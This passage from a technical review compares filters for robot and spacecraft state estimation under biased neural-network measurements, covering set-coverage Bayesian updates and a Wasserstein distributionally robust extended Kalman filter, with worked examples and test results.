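| Error | Requirement | Constant distance | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axial distance | 15 cm | 13.4 ± 0.8 cm | 4.9 ± 1.0 cm |
| Lateral position | 5 cm | 1.6 ± 0.3 cm | 1.1 ± 0.5 cm |
| Pitch and yaw | 5° | 0.9 ± 0.6° | 0.6 ± 0.3° |
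| Roll | 5° | 0.2 ± 0.2° | 0.3 ± 0.2° |

The filter met every requirement, but it barely met the one for axial distance at constant range. The axial error there averaged 13.4 cm and varied by less than a centimetre, so it was almost entirely a bias. The adjustment can't correct a bias like this, because the innovations look normal once the estimate has moved to the biased readings.

Park and D'Amico also ran 1,000 simulations with noise in the estimates of the camera spacecraft's orbit and orientation. The filter still settled to small errors when this noise was 20 times its usual level. The tests did not cover distances beyond about 8 m or a fast-tumbling satellite, and both photographed sequences used diffuse light rather than simulated direct sunlight.

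### Updating with an error set

A Kalman filter becomes overconfident under a constant bias because it treats every reading as independent evidence. Kulkarni and colleagues replace its correction step with one that requires only a set that contains the error with a stated probability, such as an 80% chance that the network's output is within ε of the true value. The new step assumes nothing about how errors are distributed inside or outside that set.

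Suppose that the predicted state is 0 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, the network outputs 1 m, and ε is 0.5 m. The update has four steps:

1. Form the error set, which runs from 0.5 to 1.5 m.
2. Compute the probability p that the prediction assigns to this set, here 24%. If p were already 80% or more, the filter would leave its estimate unchanged.
3. Multiply the predicted probability density by 0.8/p inside the set and by 0.2/(1 − p) outside it. The set now has a probability of 80%. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that no other distribution that gives the set at least 80% is closer to the prediction, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.
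4. Replace the result with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, so that the next cycle can start from it. Here the mean is 0.68 m and the standard deviation is 0.70 m.

An ordinary Kalman filter that assumed normal noise with the same 80% interval would move the estimate to 0.87 m and report a standard deviation of 0.36 m.

The difference grows when the same reading repeats. If the state is fixed and the network outputs 1 m a hundred times, the Kalman filter reports a standard deviation of 4 cm. The set-coverage filter stops updating once the set has a probability of 80%, with a mean of 0.91 m and a standard deviation of about 0.38 m. If the car is really at 0 m, the two position estimates are wrong by nearly the same distance. That error is about 26 reported standard deviations for the Kalman filter but 2.4 for the set-coverage filter, so the set-coverage filter's reported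 uncertainty is much more realistic.

The simulation of a walking robot confirmed this. A constant bias raised the Kalman filter's score from about 3 to 99.9, while the set-coverage filter scored between 1.9 and 4.0 under the same bias, depending on the coverage chosen. But the set-coverage filter's position errors were larger, at 2.60 to 3.36 m compared with 2.33 m for the Kalman filter. With independent normal noise, they were 0.85 to 1.05 m compared with 0.61 m.

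In tests on real robots, the network estimated velocity from the joints, and the error set was a box with a separate limit for each direction. Kulkarni and colleagues calibrated these limits on one recording, using only every 20th or 35th reading so that the errors would be nearly independent. Each update took 0.07 milliseconds on a laptop. The table shows position errors in metres for the Spot robot. The filters in the last two columns use the same kind of learned velocity measurement, and the Gaussian filter uses a covariance predicted by the network.

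| Sequence | Length | Leg geometry | Gaussian filter | Set-coverage filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrium | 110 m | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Corridor loop | 209 m | 3.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Downstairs | 234 m | 8.7 | 45.7 | 6.8 |
| Overpass | 169 m | 43.3 | 40.9 | 2.9 |
| Quad | 448 m | 27.6 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Average of all ten | – | 11.4 | 11.5 | 3.0 |

Most of the improvement in the average comes from the downstairs and overpass sequences, where the Gaussian filter failed badly. On the other eight, the average error was 3.6 m for the Gaussian filter and 2.6 m for the set-coverage filter. Much of that difference comes from the quad sequence, which Kulkarni and colleagues also used to calibrate the error set. The Gaussian filter did better on three of the ten sequences. On seven shorter indoor recordings of the Vision60 robot, the two filters were nearly equal, with average errors of 0.42 and 0.40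 m.

The set-coverage filter therefore loses some accuracy when the network works well but can prevent very large errors when it doesn't. But if unfamiliar terrain or lighting makes the network's errors larger than ε most of the time, the filter moves its estimate towards sets that don't contain the true value. The final approximation in step 4 also doesn't preserve the 80% exactly, and Kulkarni and colleagues have not yet formally analysed its effect.

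### Preparing for the worst noise within a given distance

In *Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep a noise model but assume it is only approximately right. Their extended Kalman filter minimises the mean squared error for the worst noise distribution within a distance θ of the nominal one.

They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Adding a constant bias of 10 cm to the noise produces a Wasserstein distance of 10 cm, and so does increasing the standard deviation of normal noise from 20 to 30 cm.

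Suppose the lane sensor has a nominal standard deviation of 20 cm, θ is 10 cm, and only the measurement noise is uncertain. A 10 cm bias would raise the mean squared noise from 0.04 to 0.05 m², but a standard deviation of 30 cm would raise it to 0.09 m². The worst case is therefore wider noise with no bias. The filter uses R = 0.09 m², which lowers its gain from 0.2 to 0.1 when the predicted variance is 0.010 m². The full method uses one distance for motion and measurement noise together, and finds the worst covariances by solving a convex optimisation problem in each cycle.

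The extended Kalman filter also makes errors when it replaces curved functions with straight lines. Jang and colleagues treat these errors as extra noise and increase θ to cover them. The increase depends on how curved the functions are and on the square of the estimation error, which in turn depends on the noise. They resolve this circular dependence by calculating a limit on the error at each step from the limit at the previous step.

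Their theorem bounds the true mean squared error from above only if the true noise lies within the chosen distance of the nominal noise and the estimate stays in a region where the curvature limits hold. The bound can be loose because it adds the sizes of possible errors instead of letting independent errors partly cancel. For the lane filter with a fixed gain of 0.2, the published formula bounds the root-mean-square error at 0.38 m even when θ is zero, although the actual error is 0.09 m. With θ = 10 cm, the bound is 0.88 m.

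Jang and colleagues tested the filter in simulations of radar tracking and robot navigation. In the tracking test, the filters used noise covariances a tenth of the true ones. Over 100 runs, the new filter had a lower average error than the standard one, especially when the target turned quickly. In navigation, it substantially reduced collisions, because the controller used the filter's reported uncertainty to set the robot's distance from obstacles.

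The published settings show that not all of these tests met the theorem's condition. In the tracking test, the true noise was about 0.35 (in mixed units) from the nominal noise, but θ was only 0.001, so the theorem did not apply. The filter still worked better than the standard one, partly because the allowance for curvature increased the distance it actually used. In the navigation test with a single obstacle, the distance was 0.249 and θ was 0.25, so the condition was narrowly met.

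In both of these tests, the true noise was normal with zero mean, and only the filter's covariance was wrong. Perception errors on unfamiliar images can be much further from the nominal model. A lane sensor with a constant 1 m bias is 1 m from that model. A network that works normally on 99% of images and is 10 m off on the rest is also about 1 m away, since √(0.01 × 10²) = 1. To cover either case, the filter would have to assume a standard deviation of 1.2 m. At the same predicted variance, its gain would fall to 0.007, and the camera would have almost no effect on the estimate, even in good conditions.

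Jang and colleagues chose θ by testing values in simulation, where the true state is known, and they suggest that engineers could also calibrate it from recorded data. If those recordings were made on dry days and a wet night produces a larger bias, the true noise lies outside the chosen distance, and the theorem no longer limits the error.
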